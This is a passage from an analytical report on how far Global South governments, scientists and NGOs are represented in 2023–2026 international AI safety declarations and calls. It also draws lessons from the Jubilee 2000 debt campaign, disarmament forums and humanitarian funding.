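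South Asia is missing from the featured individuals but has more of the organisations than any other part of the Global South. A campaign that advertises itself through laureates and former presidents can make its support look narrower than it is. But the 100 organisations differ greatly in size, and a student society at Georgia Tech and a network of Bangladeshi NGOs each count as one. Adding the individuals to the organisations would also count some support twice, because some people are on one list and their organisations on the other, as with Sesan and Paradigm Initiative, Yi Zeng and the Beijing institute he heads, and Dan Hendrycks and the Center for AI Safety.

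The Call's three organisers are all based in the North: CeSIA (the French Center for AI Safety) in Paris, the research centre CHAI in Berkeley, and The Future Society, an American non-profit that also works from Europe. They launched the Call with 20 partner organisations. In the six months after the launch, the campaign held six workshops, two in Paris and one each in New York, London, Singapore and Delhi. Participants came from Brazil, India and Singapore as well as from the North, but no workshop took place in Africa or Latin America.

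### Scientists' statements and dialogues

The extinction-risk statement of May 2023 gives a job or institution for each signatory but no nationality, so workplace is the only way to sort the whole list by country. The best-known signatories were the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both work in Canada, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Two prominent Chinese scientists, Ya-Qin Zhang and Yi Zeng, also signed. James Manyika, another signatory, grew up in Zimbabwe but counts as American by workplace because he is a senior executive at Google. If many other signatories have similar histories, sorting by workplace understates how many have first-hand experience of a poor country.

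The percentage of signatories from the Global South would be least informative for the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. Anyone could sign it online, and more than 100,000 people did, so where the signatures came from depends heavily on where the statement was publicised. The signatories who attracted news coverage were largely American and British, such as the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

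The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of closed meetings that began in England in October 2023, bring together leading Western and Chinese scientists to find out what experts from rival powers can agree on. The conveners have included Bengio and Stuart Russell from the West and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang from China. Membership is narrow by design, and a Kenyan or Brazilian participant isn't essential to the meetings' purpose. The results are good evidence of agreement between the Western and Chinese participants, but not of what anyone else thinks, which people citing them can easily forget. The Global Call's website attributes a proposed ban on self-replicating AI to "high-level Chinese and US Scientists", but elsewhere on the same page it describes the dialogue's 2024 Beijing statement, which asks for limits on such systems, as a consensus of "leading international experts".

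Another letter followed the hacking incidents of summer 2026. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that its signatories came from 34 countries. This figure doesn't show how evenly they were distributed, since a letter with 367 American signatories and one from each of 33 other countries would have the same total. Organisers who want to show breadth should publish the number of signatories per country, which takes a few minutes if they already have the affiliations.

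Adding up the signatories of all these texts would exaggerate the size of the coalition, because some people signed more than one. Hinton and Bengio signed the extinction statement, the Global Call, the superintelligence statement and the October 2026 letter. All four dialogue conveners just named are among the Global Call's 65 featured signatories.

### The Paris Call and earlier government texts

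Six states signed the Paris Call at its launch. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists them as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Bahrain, a rich country of fewer than two million people, was the only G77 member. Every signatory except France had already signed the Norwegian-Finnish Call, so the Paris Call initially added one government to the coalition.

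ABC Color reports that the leaders of Sierra Leone, Japan and Britain also took part in the meeting, and Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* lists the same six signatories, so all three countries attended without signing on the day. A count of signatures therefore leaves out Sierra Leone, a low-income country that took part in the discussion.

Ten AI companies also signed. BetaKit and Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, together name five of them: OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft from the United States, Mistral from France and Cohere from Canada. None of the five is headquartered in a G77 country.

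Within two weeks, 17 states supported the Paris Call, according to Head Topics. Another report's figure of 18 heads of state and government would be consistent with this if one country supplied two leaders, as Finland did in September. Depending on how many of the 11 newcomers belong to the G77, the group's share of the supporting states could be anywhere between 6% and 71%. A recount of the names could therefore completely change the verdict on the Paris Call, but not on the Norwegian-Finnish call.

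These launch lists can be compared with the lists of governments that signed statements at earlier summits. The summit lists come from the British government for Bletchley, Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* for Seoul, and the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) for the February 2025 Paris summit, whose statement concerned inclusive and sustainable AI. China signed at Bletchley and Paris. It counts as a state but not as a G77 member.

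| Text | Date | States | G77 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 | 11 (39%) |
| Seoul ministerial statement | May 2024 | 27 | 10 (37%) |
| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | 58 | 16 (28%) |
| Norwegian-Finnish Call, at launch | September 2026 | 20 | 5 (25%) |
| Paris Call, at launch | November 2026 | 6 | 1 (17%) |

The falling percentages do not establish growing exclusion, because the lists are too different to compare directly. The hosts of Bletchley and Seoul chose whom to invite and could aim for a spread of regions. The two texts of 2026 remain open for signature, so their launch lists show their narrowest support. The New Delhi statement of February 2026 also interrupts the decline. Only about 60 UN members are outside the G77, so at least 25 or so of the statement's 86 signatories must be G77 members, and the real figure is very probably much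 higher.

G77 countries made up a smaller share of the signatories to the 2025 Paris statement, which was about inclusion, than of those in Seoul, where ministers discussed thresholds for severe risk. Five texts are too few to establish a pattern, but they do not support the common assumption that a text about access automatically attracts a larger share of signatories from the Global South than a text about danger. No Caribbean or Pacific island state signed any of the five at its launch.

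Which countries join later will depend on which forum takes the Norwegian-Finnish proposal further. DCNews quotes Stubb as preferring a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency within the UN, but keeping other options open so that nobody rejects the idea just because of the UN's name. Støre said he would welcome the G7 and the G20 taking it up, since they are more focused. The G7 has no G77 members. Six of the 19 countries in the G20 (32%) belong to the G77, and the African Union also has a seat.

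### States outside every initiative

In 2024 the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts whom Guterres had appointed, examined which of the 193 member states took part in seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. The initiatives included the AI principles of the OECD and the G20, the Council of Europe's treaty negotiations, and the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. The body's report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, found that Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States took part in all seven. Another 118 countries, or 61% of the UN's members, took part in none, and most of those were in the Global South.

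The figure of 118 depends on which initiatives the advisory body counted. States can't join the G7 or the G20 just because they care about AI, and the Bletchley and Seoul summits were by invitation. If the advisory body had included UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which all of UNESCO's members adopted, almost no state would have counted as left out. The figure therefore measures access to selective groups, not the number of governments with no interest in AI.

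The count of 118 excluded states is a useful test for the newer Calls, because a coalition can add G77 members without including any state that had been left out. Kenya, Singapore and the UAE had already signed at Bletchley, and South Africa belongs to the G20. As far as the membership lists show, only Bahrain and Kazakhstan, of the Norwegian-Finnish Call's 20 launch states, had belonged to none of the seven initiatives, so the launch brought in roughly two of the 118.

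The General Assembly asked for geographical balance on the UN's Scientific Panel and allowed no more than two of its 40 members to share a nationality. This guarantees at least 20 nationalities and limits Americans and Chinese together to four seats, or 10%. By comparison, people working in the United States alone fill 37% of the places on the Global Call's page. The Panel's cap applies to citizenship, however, so a Ghanaian professor in Massachusetts would count towards Ghana. Many members could therefore work in a few rich countries, although no more than two can come from the same institution. The Global Dialogue is a meeting of all UN members, so its formal membership has no comparable problem, but some countries may not be able to afford to send an AI specialist to Geneva.

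### Influence, consent and motive

Singapore and Moldova each count as one state on the Norwegian-Finnish list. In late October Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, joined an online meeting with Støre, Stubb and other leaders, and afterwards proposed a pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents. He compared it to aviation, where investigators learn from near misses as well as crashes. If the pilot goes ahead, a G77 member will have shaped the most concrete part of the initiative. The G77's 25% share of the list does not reflect that influence, since the share would be the same if all five G77 governments had signed a finished text and had no further role.

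The list also can't show who agreed to what. William Ruto's name doesn't show whether Kenya's parliament discussed the Call or whether his officials changed any of its wording. The text calls for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", and for countries in all regions to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. Southern governments may have insisted on those clauses, or Norwegian and Finnish drafters may have added them to attract Southern governments. Drafts and negotiating records could settle the question.

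Governments' motives for signing are just as hard to infer. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits its supporters to advanced AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". One government might sign because it wants AI to be safe and secure, another because it wants access to AI to be widespread, and a small Gulf state mainly to be seen alongside France and Canada.

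A missing signature does not prove opposition. France stayed off the September list but launched its own text seven weeks later. Stanciuc reported in September that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to broker a global AI agreement during his country's G20 presidency, although he had also not signed. The many G77 governments absent from both lists may dislike the texts, be waiting for a UN process, or have no official responsible for answering the invitation, and some may never have received one.

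## How signatories are recruited beyond the major powers

The way organisers recruited signatories helps show whether they tried to reach the Global South. The Global Call for AI Red Lines offers the best evidence, because its organisers published their rules for signing and answered questions about how they wrote the text.

### From the first draft to the launch

CeSIA started the project after the Paris AI summit of February 2025 and took about seven months to finish it. Its director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, recalled that some of his team had expected to finish in ten days. He was replying to readers' comments on *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates*, the announcement on LessWrong, an English-language forum popular with AI safety researchers.

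The organisers considered using the word "extinction" but left it out because, they said, it would have kept most heads of state and organisations from signing. The text warns instead about losing meaningful human control, which advisers and early signatories thought policymakers would find more concrete. Because the organisers wanted their signatures, the people they approached early influenced the wording without drafting it. Someone approached in the last week would have had much less influence. The organisers haven't said who the early signatories were, so it's unclear whether any lived in the Global South.

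Campaigners usually start with people they know. One LessWrong reader who signed after the launch had heard about the project beforehand and credited CeSIA's work with changing their views on policy. The initial names in Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* include more than 20 current employees of Google and Google DeepMind, several with no title beyond software engineer, but only about five people with posts in Africa. A campaign run from Paris and Berkeley could easily produce that ratio without anyone deciding to exclude Africans. Some signatories from the Global South were on the initial list, including a judge on Senegal's supreme court, an official in Lagos State's education ministry and a former chairman of Indonesia's information commission.

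Language can affect what people sign as well as whether they hear about it. The Global Call for AI Red Lines has a French version, which should help recruit signatories in West and Central Africa, although the signatories' statements on that page are in English. The French text calls for an "accord politique international" (international political agreement), while the English calls for an "international agreement". Diplomats often use "political agreement" for a deal that isn't legally binding, so lawyers who signed different versions could reasonably disagree about whether they had endorsed a binding agreement.

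Short deadlines favour governments that already have AI specialists. If the hacking incidents of summer 2026 prompted the Norwegian-Finnish text, its drafters had about two months before the launch. A foreign ministry with an AI unit can approve a page of text in days, but one that has to consult the communications ministry and then the president's office may miss the launch. Governments that miss it can still sign, since the version that the President of Finland published "remains open for endorsement from leaders of other countries", but they can no longer change the text.

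### The test of "significant standing"

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* invites "individuals and organizations of significant standing or achievement" to sign by filling in a form. The campaign's team reviews each submission before publishing it and sends a confirmation email, which can take up to 48 hours. Some checking is sensible, since the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter briefly carried forged signatures, including one in the name of China's president.

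The invitation doesn't define "standing". If it means a Nobel prize, a chair at a famous university or a senior job at an AI company, it favours the countries where most of those are found. It would also miss other kinds of standing, such as that of someone who has spent twenty years building community radio in Bangladesh.

The reviewers seem fairly lenient, since the published names include a doctoral student and a regional manager at a furniture company. The phrase "significant standing" may put off more people than the reviewers reject. A district health officer in Malawi could read it and decide not to apply, while a junior engineer at Google assumes that it covers her. The organisers would not know they had lost the health officer, who wouldn't appear even among the rejected applications.

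### Why people and governments sign

Few signatories from the Global South have explained their decision in public. Of the eight signatories whose statements appear on the campaign's site, only Maria Ressa works in a G77 country. Her list of dangers begins with "epistemic chaos", ahead of engineered pandemics, which fits her years of exposing disinformation as a journalist in the Philippines. AI Safety Türkiye's *Global Call for Red Lines*, from outside the G77, gives reasons close to the organisers' own, arguing that the worst uses of AI need binding rules and that the treaties on nuclear and biological weapons prove countries can cooperate.

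CIVICUS, an alliance of civil society groups based in Johannesburg, interviewed Gabriel Wang of AI4NGO, an international organisation that helps NGOs use AI. In the interview, *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, Wang says groups like his bring excluded voices into policy debates, build coalitions and turn ethical principles into practice. AI4NGO isn't among the organisations listed on the Call's website, so the interview is better evidence of why an NGO might support the Call than of why one signed. Wang wants excluded groups to have "meaningful representation in policy debates", which signing a finished text does little to provide.

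South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, had his own position on AI before he signed the Norwegian-Finnish Call. About a week earlier, at a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies in New Delhi, he proposed an international mechanism for independent scientific evaluation of AI. iAfrica's *Ramaphosa Proposes BRICS Mechanism for Independent Scientific Evaluation of AI* reports that he also wanted mandatory reporting of serious incidents, stronger safeguards as capabilities grow, and investment in developing countries' own AI capacity. ITWeb's *Ramaphosa warns against ‘reckless’ AI approach* reports that he cited Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in support of outside checks on AI companies.

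The Call he then signed covers evaluation and incident reporting but not the investment. Its clause on access to expertise and evaluation falls well short of funding AI development at home. He may have asked for the investment and been refused, or thought BRICS was a better place to pursue it. Either way, his speech makes it unlikely that he signed only as a courtesy to Norway and Finland.

### What signing costs and brings

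For a scientist, the risk of signing depends largely on the employer. Several of the Global Call's African signatories hold government posts and signed with their official titles, which could cause trouble if their ministers disagreed. A scientist who signs appears on the same list as Nobel laureates and may receive invitations as a result. Segerie counted 300 media mentions of the Call, and Yoshua Bengio presented it to the UN Security Council. But reporters are mostly interested in the famous names, and of the ten news organisations that Segerie highlights, only *The Hindu* is based in a G77 country.

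Before signing, an NGO has to consider its donors and its government. The initial signatories include the programme director for AI governance at Open Philanthropy, a large American funder of AI safety work, so a group hoping for a grant there has no reason to fear that signing would count against it. A donor that funds rural clinics might question why its partner is campaigning about self-replicating software. India's government can cancel an NGO's licence to receive foreign money, which gives NGOs there a reason to avoid campaigns that look foreign, although Indian groups did sign. Opponents at home may also accuse a signatory of adopting a rich country's worries.

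Signing may also give a small NGO access to meetings it couldn't get into alone. The campaign says it has engaged diplomats from more than twenty countries, and UNESCO's network of civil society and academic groups now has a subgroup on AI red lines. Groups without an office in New York or Geneva have the most to gain from these contacts, if the organisers share them.

Endorsing a non-binding text has so far had few consequences for governments. Two months after signing, Ramaphosa took a delegation to Silicon Valley to meet technology companies and investors. He said that South Africans must not be "merely consumers" of technology controlled elsewhere, according to allAfrica's *South Africa*, and he repeated that AI should remain under human oversight. His support for mandatory testing evidently didn't stop him from seeking business with the industry it would regulate. A treaty could have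 more serious consequences, particularly for a country that depends on trade with the United States, which has rejected global governance of AI.

### Signing, being consulted, drafting and holding a veto

A signatory accepts a text as it stands, as the states that joined the Norwegian-Finnish Call after its launch did.

People who are consulted can state their views, but others decide how to use them. According to *Civil society*, a page on the OECD's AI policy site, thousands of citizens and experts consulted for the 2025 Paris summit, along with civil society groups in a poll, gave priority to "clear and enforceable red lines". The Global Call's organisers could cite that as support, but the respondents had no control over the text. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance consults on a larger scale. Its first meeting drew some 2,200 participants, according to the Global Network Initiative,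 a group of companies, NGOs and academics. Its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, reviewed the process at a session where it was acknowledged that some people had not yet been reached.

Countries that help draft a text decide what goes into it before others debate it. In 2025 the ambassadors of Costa Rica, a G77 member, and Spain led the negotiations on the General Assembly resolution that created the UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue, and prepared its drafts. Barbados had a similar opportunity as co-host of the Bridgetown summit, because the final appeal came from the hosts. Berliner Zeitung reports that Prime Minister Mia Mottley insisted at the summit that any AI system her government buys must come with the right to switch it off. A host can present such a demand to ministers and companies, while a country that endorses the appeal a month later can at most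 attach a statement.

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons take place under a weapons convention whose parties decide by consensus, so India or Cuba can veto an agreement just as Russia or the United States can. No Call gives its signatories this power, since each can only withhold their own name. But enough refusals from people the organisers badly want can block a single word almost as a veto would, as happened with "extinction". A government or scientist has that kind of influence only if they are asked early and their absence would hurt the campaign.

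### Groups that could help to write a text

Organisers who want Southern co-drafters can already find people who know the subject. In Nairobi, the ILINA Program trains African researchers to work on AI governance and catastrophic risk. AI Safety Nigeria runs courses for researchers and policymakers, many of them new to the subject. The University of Cape Town hosts the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security. The Global Center on AI Governance, whose founder Rachel Adams signed the Global Call, has published a proposed African agenda for AI safety, and writing one takes similar work to drafting a Call.

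In India, Digital Futures Lab studies the social effects of technology, and both the organisation and its founder, Urvashi Aneja, signed the Global Call. The chief executive and one of the co-founders of AI Safety Asia, which works on AI governance across the region, were initial signatories, although the organisation itself is not on the list. AI Safety Vietnam is listed as an organisation.

None of the African groups just named signed as an organisation. The African organisations that did sign work mainly on digital rights, technology policy or open government. The specialists may have declined, signed only as individuals or never been asked. There are also few of them, and many people who work on AI safety in Africa do it alongside another job. If every new campaign asked the same few people to comment on drafts at short notice, they would have little time left for their own research.

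### Tokenism and the late signature

Tokenism means including people to make a group look broad without giving them influence over what it does. The Global Call could be accused of this because Ressa, who works in Manila, announced it at the UN, while CeSIA and The Future Society manage the campaign. Her role alone doesn't prove tokenism, since she may have had as much influence over the text as she wanted. The accusation is stronger in the case of a signatory who first saw the text in its final form and whose country the organisers then mentioned to reporters.

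Organisers can reply that even a late signatory becomes a member of the campaign, with standing to change what it does next. There is still plenty to decide, because the Global Call doesn't endorse any specific red line and leaves scientists and diplomats to define them. The accompanying list of historical precedents has also changed since the launch. It originally included the treaties on nuclear non-proliferation and biological weapons, and now adds the bans on landmines and nuclear weapons as proof that middle powers and civil society can make binding rules without the largest military powers. Many developing countries would find the added precedents more encouraging.

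It isn't clear that signatories caused the change, though. On LessWrong, a reader objected that the Biological Weapons Convention was a poor precedent because it had no verification and the Soviet Union had cheated. Segerie promised to see whether the team could add a caveat. The reader got that response by posting in English on a forum that Segerie reads, and didn't need to be a signatory to do so.

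The published rules cover how to sign but give signatories no vote on the campaign's later positions. According to the site, its answers to common questions "may not capture every signatory's individual views". A signatory who objects can write to the organisers or withdraw in public. A Nobel laureate who withdrew would make the news, but a small group such as Gambia Participates probably wouldn't. The organisers would have a stronger reply to the charge of tokenism if they put their proposed red lines to all the signatories before taking them to governments, and published the objections.

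## Power between Northern and Southern organisations in joint campaigns

Signatories who object to a campaign's plans have little influence if another organisation pays for the campaign, chooses its demands, speaks for it in public and attends the negotiations. When NGOs from rich and poor countries work together, the richer partner usually does most of these things. Research on debt, disarmament, indigenous rights and humanitarian aid gives some idea of how much this imbalance matters and what might reduce it.

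### Money

The best figures on funding come from humanitarian aid, because donors set themselves a public target. In 2016 a group of donor governments, UN agencies and international NGOs agreed a set of reforms called the Grand Bargain, which included a promise to give at least 25% of their humanitarian funding to local and national organisations "as directly as possible" by 2020. According to Devex's *Why the 'Grand Bargain' failed to deliver its promise of local funding*, only 3.4% went to them directly in 2020, and the share later fell to 1.8%.

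Those figures leave out money that first passes through a UN agency or an international NGO. *The state of international humanitarian funding to local and national actors* (Pearson and Rieger, 2026) counts this money as well as direct funding. It found that local and national bodies received 9.5% of the total in 2024, or about $3.6 billion, down from 10.8% in 2023. Only 61% of the 2024 money could be traced, but if local and national bodies received the same proportion of the untraced money as of the traced money, their share would still be only about 16%.

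Even the 9.5% figure overstates funding for independent local organisations, because the definition of "local" includes governments, though it excludes national branches of international NGOs. A Saudi grant to another state's treasury therefore counts towards the target.

The UN's country-based pooled funds, in which donors put money into a single pot for one country, do much better. In 2025, local and national bodies received 46% of the money. Some funds passed on more than 70% and others less than 5%, and in nearly all of them a few recipients got most of the money. The target therefore seems achievable where a fund has a mechanism for reaching local groups, though the money may reach only a few of those groups.

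Pearson and Rieger also found that UN agencies give larger grants, on average, to international NGOs than to local ones, and that international organisations seem to get more flexible funding. A local group that depends on its international partner for its next small grant has a reason not to contradict that partner.

### Choosing the issue

*Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (Carpenter, Duygulu and colleagues, 2014) examines why activists take up some causes and ignore others. It draws on focus groups with people who work on human security, a field that covers weapons, war crimes and similar threats to civilians. Participants mentioned the qualities of the person promoting an issue, the organisation that might adopt it, the political context, the issue itself and relations within the network. When they judged specific causes, they returned most often to the last two. People like to think that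 they choose on merit, so the participants' admission that relationships mattered is fairly convincing.

For her book *"Lost" Causes*, Carpenter added surveys and an analysis of campaign websites, and concluded that access to the network affects someone's influence over its priorities. A newcomer has to persuade one of a few central organisations, which she calls hubs. Autonomous weapons are one of her examples. World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy* reports that Human Rights Watch and other well-known groups paid the subject little attention for years despite being lobbied, and that others readily joined once Human Rights Watch took the lead in 2012.

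Many of the early campaigners against autonomous weapons were European or American academics, and living in a rich country didn't guarantee them a hearing. But a group in Accra will usually know fewer people at a New York headquarters than a professor in Sheffield does. If the group wanted an AI risk coalition to campaign on something new, it would probably have to persuade one of the organisations that already run the Calls.

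### Speaking for the campaign

Local groups often change their message before any foreign partner asks them to. In *The Marketing of Rebellion*, the American political scientist Clifford Bob argues that these groups compete for scarce foreign help, which "goes to the savviest, not the neediest". He studied documents and interviewed more than 45 local activists and NGO leaders, focusing on the Zapatista rebels in Mexico and the Ogoni, an ethnic group in Nigeria's oil-producing delta.

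In 1990 the Ogoni movement's main demands were political autonomy and a share of the oil revenue from its land. Foreign NGOs were wary of an ethnic dispute, and the movement won much more support after it emphasised the environmental damage done by Shell and other oil companies. The pollution was real, but the new message put the demand that foreigners found easiest to support ahead of the movement's original demands. Clifford Bob warns that leaders who sell a cause abroad may undermine its original goals or alienate their supporters at home.

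An African AI group could face similar pressure. If foundations in California pay for work on catastrophic risk, a group that cares mainly about fraud or surveillance has a reason to describe those problems as steps towards catastrophe. Its funders may then cite its statements as evidence that Africans share their priorities.

Northern organisations can also speak for people they haven't asked. *Political Responsibility in NGO Advocacy* (Jordan and van Tuijl, 1998) gives an example from 1995, when the World Bank abandoned a planned dam in Nepal's Arun valley. International NGOs issued a statement that presumed Nepalis were dancing in the streets. Nepali NGOs, which had also opposed the dam, were at first afraid to show satisfaction because some people in the area had hoped to benefit from it.

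### Getting into the negotiations

Article 36, a British weapons policy organisation, collected participation data from 13 international disarmament forums for 2010 to 2014. Using these data, *Disarmament, development and patterns of marginalisation in international forums* (Minor, 2016) concludes that poorer countries were less likely to attend, speak or hold formal roles, and that they sent smaller delegations when they did attend. Article 36's *Women and multilateral disarmament forums* (2015) cautions that participant lists are imperfect evidence because some people register but never attend.

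Figures from a 2016 UN working group in Geneva show the size of the gap. The group discussed how to achieve a world without nuclear weapons, and every state had the right to speak. *UN nuclear talks* (Minor, 2016) counts the states that had made their own statement by the first day of the May session. Article 36's *State participation at the UN nuclear talks* covers the February and May sessions together.

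| Income group | Had spoken by early May | Had spoken by the end of the May session |
|---|---|---|
| High | 31% | 40% |
| Upper-middle | 25% | 40% |
| Lower-middle | 21% | 24% |
| Low | 9% | 15% |

High-income states were more than three times as likely as low-income ones to have spoken by early May, and still more than twice as likely by the end of the session. These figures somewhat understate the participation of low-income countries, which often join regional group statements. States with a small diplomatic mission in Geneva, or none, were also much less likely to attend in February.

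Poor countries' votes helped the majority win even when their delegates had said little. The working group recommended negotiations on a ban, which produced a treaty in 2017. Speaking less is probably a greater disadvantage in talks that proceed by consensus, or where a few active delegations write the text.

NGOs show a similar imbalance. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports a "striking lack of geographic diversity" among civil society delegates at meetings on the ban treaty. Japanese groups alone sent 79 of the at least 703 delegates to one meeting in New York. Poor countries can therefore make up most of the governments at a meeting even when few of the campaigners who brief those governments come from poor countries.

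### Political responsibility in joint advocacy

Jordan and van Tuijl argue that an NGO that takes a village's complaint to Washington has a "political responsibility" towards the villagers, even if it never claimed to represent them, because it is acting where they can't easily follow. This responsibility covers how partners divide the work between places, set the agenda, raise and share money, pass on information (how much, how often and in what language), and formalise their relations.

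They drew on campaign files, published accounts and their own experience to sort joint campaigns into four types and illustrate each with a case. The outcomes in the table include later events.

| Case | Type | Aims of local and foreign groups | Accountability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narmada dam, India | Hybrid | Interlocking | High | World Bank funding ended, but India completed the dam |
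| Arun dam, Nepal | Concurrent | Compatible | Medium | World Bank withdrew; an Indian company began a larger dam in 2018 |
| Scott Paper plantation, Indonesia | Disassociated | Conflicting | Low | Company withdrew |
| Oil in Huaorani territory, Ecuador | Competitive | Opposing | None | Conoco left and another company drilled |

In the Narmada campaign, foreign groups took only the risks that the most exposed people in the valley could bear. When local activists refused to take part in an academic study, the foreign groups refused too. The local movement could enforce these limits because it was the main source of information and could cut off anyone who went too far.

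The Scott Paper case went very differently. In 1988 the American company announced a tree farm and pulp mill in the Indonesian province of Irian Jaya. Local NGOs translated the plans, discussed them with villagers and broadly accepted the project. They bargained for jobs, compensation and control over its effects, and Scott was willing to discuss leasing the land instead of buying it. International groups threatened a consumer boycott unless the company left the rainforest and tribal land untouched. They suspected that years of intimidation had worn the local people down, which was not an unreasonable fear under Indonesia's military-backed government. Scott withdrew in October 1989. A local NGO then wrote to ask what its foreign allies would do when a company less willing to negotiate took Scott's place.

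Jordan and van Tuijl's cases give no reason to think that accountable campaigns win more often, though they didn't set out to measure success. Scott left Irian Jaya although the campaign against it was badly coordinated, and India finished the Narmada dam despite the best-run campaign of the four. Better coordination in Irian Jaya would still have mattered, because local and foreign groups wanted different things and the foreign groups got what they wanted.

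An AI campaign could repeat this mistake if it fought to keep a risky system out of a country where local groups wanted to use it on better terms.

### What happened to the debt campaign

Jubilee 2000, a campaign that began in Britain in 1996, asked rich countries to cancel the unpayable debts of the poorest countries by the end of 2000. Campaigners formed a human chain around the G7 summit in Cologne in June 1999 and presented a petition with 17 million signatures. By then the campaign had about 60 national coalitions. Its London secretariat had worked hard to recruit African coalitions, partly because a campaign on behalf of poor people would have had less moral authority without their participation.

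African campaigners agreed that the debts should be cancelled, but they called them illegitimate, because of colonial rule and the policies that lenders had imposed since. British and American leaders mostly called them unsustainable, meaning that poor countries couldn't pay them without great suffering. A creditor can forgive part of an unsustainable debt and set conditions, but a borrower doesn't owe an illegitimate one, so the creditor has no right to ask for anything in return. Latin American groups took a similar position to the African campaigners, and Third World Network traces the word "illegitimate" to the platform those groups adopted in January 1999.

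To qualify for debt relief, a government had to follow economic programmes set by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, which typically required privatisation and public spending cuts. Several leaders of Jubilee Afrika, the African coalition, had protested against these programmes for years, and some had gone into exile.

In early 1999 the American coalition helped draft a debt relief bill that Jim Leach, a Republican congressman, introduced. The drafters thought Congress would never agree to abolish the conditions, so they tried to soften them. African campaigners wrote to members of Congress asking them not to support the bill's main provisions on multilateral debt. They also complained to the Americans that nobody had consulted them first. The resentment was worse because the British coalition had a budget of £2 million while Jubilee Afrika struggled to pay its costs.

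In March 1999 a declaration by Southern campaigners, which the World Council of Churches published, called for a "strong South-South coalition and our own agenda". In June the G7 agreed in Cologne to offer more debt relief, sooner and to more countries, but kept the conditions attached to it. Northern coalitions said this didn't go far enough, while Southern ones rejected the whole scheme. In November about a hundred Southern delegates met in Johannesburg and founded Jubilee South. According to Bretton Woods Project's *Jubilee South summit* (1999), they intended to work "with, not for, Northern campaigns".

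The Northern strategy eventually won roughly $100 billion of debt relief for 37 countries, most of them African, through the Cologne scheme and a further agreement in 2005. Demanding unconditional repudiation seems unlikely to have won as much from the G7. But to get relief, governments had to accept the economic conditions that many African campaigners had opposed from the start.

Jubilee South won less money, but its argument had some success. Bretton Woods Project's *Dakar 2000* (2001) reports that Jubilee South activists again demanded total, unconditional debt cancellation at a meeting in Senegal in December 2000. The Northern coalitions agreed to work on the question of illegitimate debt, though they still disagreed about reparations and refusing to pay. In 2006 Norway cancelled debts from a failed ship-export programme and accepted part of the blame as a creditor, a position close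 to the Southern argument. Norwegian campaigners had pressed for this for years, so they share the credit with Jubilee South.

Both sides therefore achieved something despite the split. But the split came after the Cologne deal, and an earlier one might have weakened the pressure on the G7.

### Lessons for AI campaigns

AI campaigners should bring in partners from several regions before they settle their demands. The Leach bill is the best evidence for this, because its American drafters met about once a week for months while the people who would live with the conditions had no part in the drafting. In Irian Jaya, earlier contact would at least have revealed that local groups wanted better terms. Sharing the drafting could easily add two or three months to a text like the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which took seven. It could also reduce the number of signatures, since Southern drafters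 might ask for wider access to powerful models, which some scientists would refuse to endorse. But if the organisers find the disagreement before the launch, they can still drop the clause or publish two texts.

Regional offices need budgets that they control. Campaigners in London helped Jubilee Afrika set up a secretariat, but it had too little money to match the Northern coalitions' lobbying. The Grand Bargain's record suggests that organisers should write a regional share into the first budget, because a promise to pass money on later is easy to break. Jordan and van Tuijl recommend separating the people who hand out grants from those who lobby, which would let a partner reject a position without risking its income.

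The Narmada campaign is evidence against sending partners much money. Wealthier groups paid for telephone calls and faxes but sent almost no cash, and Jordan and van Tuijl think this kept relations healthy. That approach suited a valley with its own mass movement, but it would suit AI less well because many African specialists already do this work alongside another job. Hiring regional staff might take half a year, and an office with its own money can campaign for something its founders dislike. NEAR's *Under pressure* (2025), a statement from a network of local and national organisations, calls the Grand Bargain's model, steered mainly by international actors, "no longer legitimate". A coalition that funds independent partners should expect similar criticism.

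Funding travel and translation would do little harm to unity. Article 36's figures suggest that this funding is needed, and its *Briefing for UN General Assembly First Committee on disarmament and development* recommends sponsorship, training, and attention to where meetings take place and how long they last. The evidence that sponsorship works is weaker. The 2016 nuclear talks had a sponsorship programme, and the share of low-income states that had spoken rose from 9% to 15% during May, but more rich states also spoke as the session went on, so sponsorship may not explain the rise. The case for translation rests on two campaigns. In Narmada, campaigners translated international documents into tribal languages, and in Irian Jaya, villagers could discuss the plans because local NGOs had translated them. Each translation can delay a text by days or weeks, especially if lawyers have to check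 that the versions mean the same thing. Delegates may also need weeks to get a visa.

Coalitions also need a procedure for dissent. It could give partners two weeks' notice before anyone endorses a bill or treaty text in the coalition's name, and let those who object keep their names off it and publish their reasons on the campaign's website. None of the campaigns described above seems to have had a formal procedure like this, so the evidence is indirect. African debt campaigners had to lobby against their own allies in Congress, whereas in Dakar the two sides agreed that the debt was illegitimate while openly disagreeing about reparations. Two weeks' notice would be impossible on the last night of a negotiation, so delegates would need to agree beforehand what they could accept. Another drawback is that opponents would quote the published objections, but Congress received the African campaigners'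 objections even without such a procedure.

### Southern organisations as elites

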